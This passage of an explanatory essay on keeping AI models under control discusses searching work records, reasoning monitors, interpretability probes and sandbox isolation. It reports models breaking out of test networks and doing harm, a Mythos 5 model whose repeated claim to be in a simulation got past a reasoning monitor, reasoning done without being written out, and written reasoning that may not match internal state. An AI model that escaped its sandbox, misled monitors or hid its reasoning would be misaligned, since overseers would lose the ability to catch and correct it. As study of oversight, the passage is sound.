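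Armies deal with part of this by watching officers off duty, when they aren't performing for an examiner. The nearest equivalent for a model is searching the records of its ordinary work. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records after the break-ins and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew of. But one of the company's new monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor also accepted that claim. The reviewer in auto mode, which isn't shown that reasoning, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

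Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to a model's thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thoughts, and his team is working on monitors that inspect the model's internal activity directly. No medical board can inspect a launch officer's thinking this way. So far the technique has given only hints, such as results in the September assessment that "weakly" suggested some of what Mythos 5 wrote did not match its internal state.

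For now, the measured restraint of these models is far weaker than a good lock. Suppose a sealed test network lets a model out once in 1,000 exercises, and a model that gets out does harm 30% of the time, as the newer ones did in Anthropic's simulation. Harm then occurs in three of every 10,000 exercises. The network reduces the harm by a factor of 1,000, and the model's judgment reduces it by a further factor of about three. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises properly would have prevented the break-ins.

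However, a lock works only if it can detect a difference between a proper action and a wrongful one, and sometimes there is none to detect. Philadelphia's police tip form has to accept messages from strangers who say they saw something. The website cannot distinguish a true tip from an invented one, and only the model that wrote the tip could have done so.
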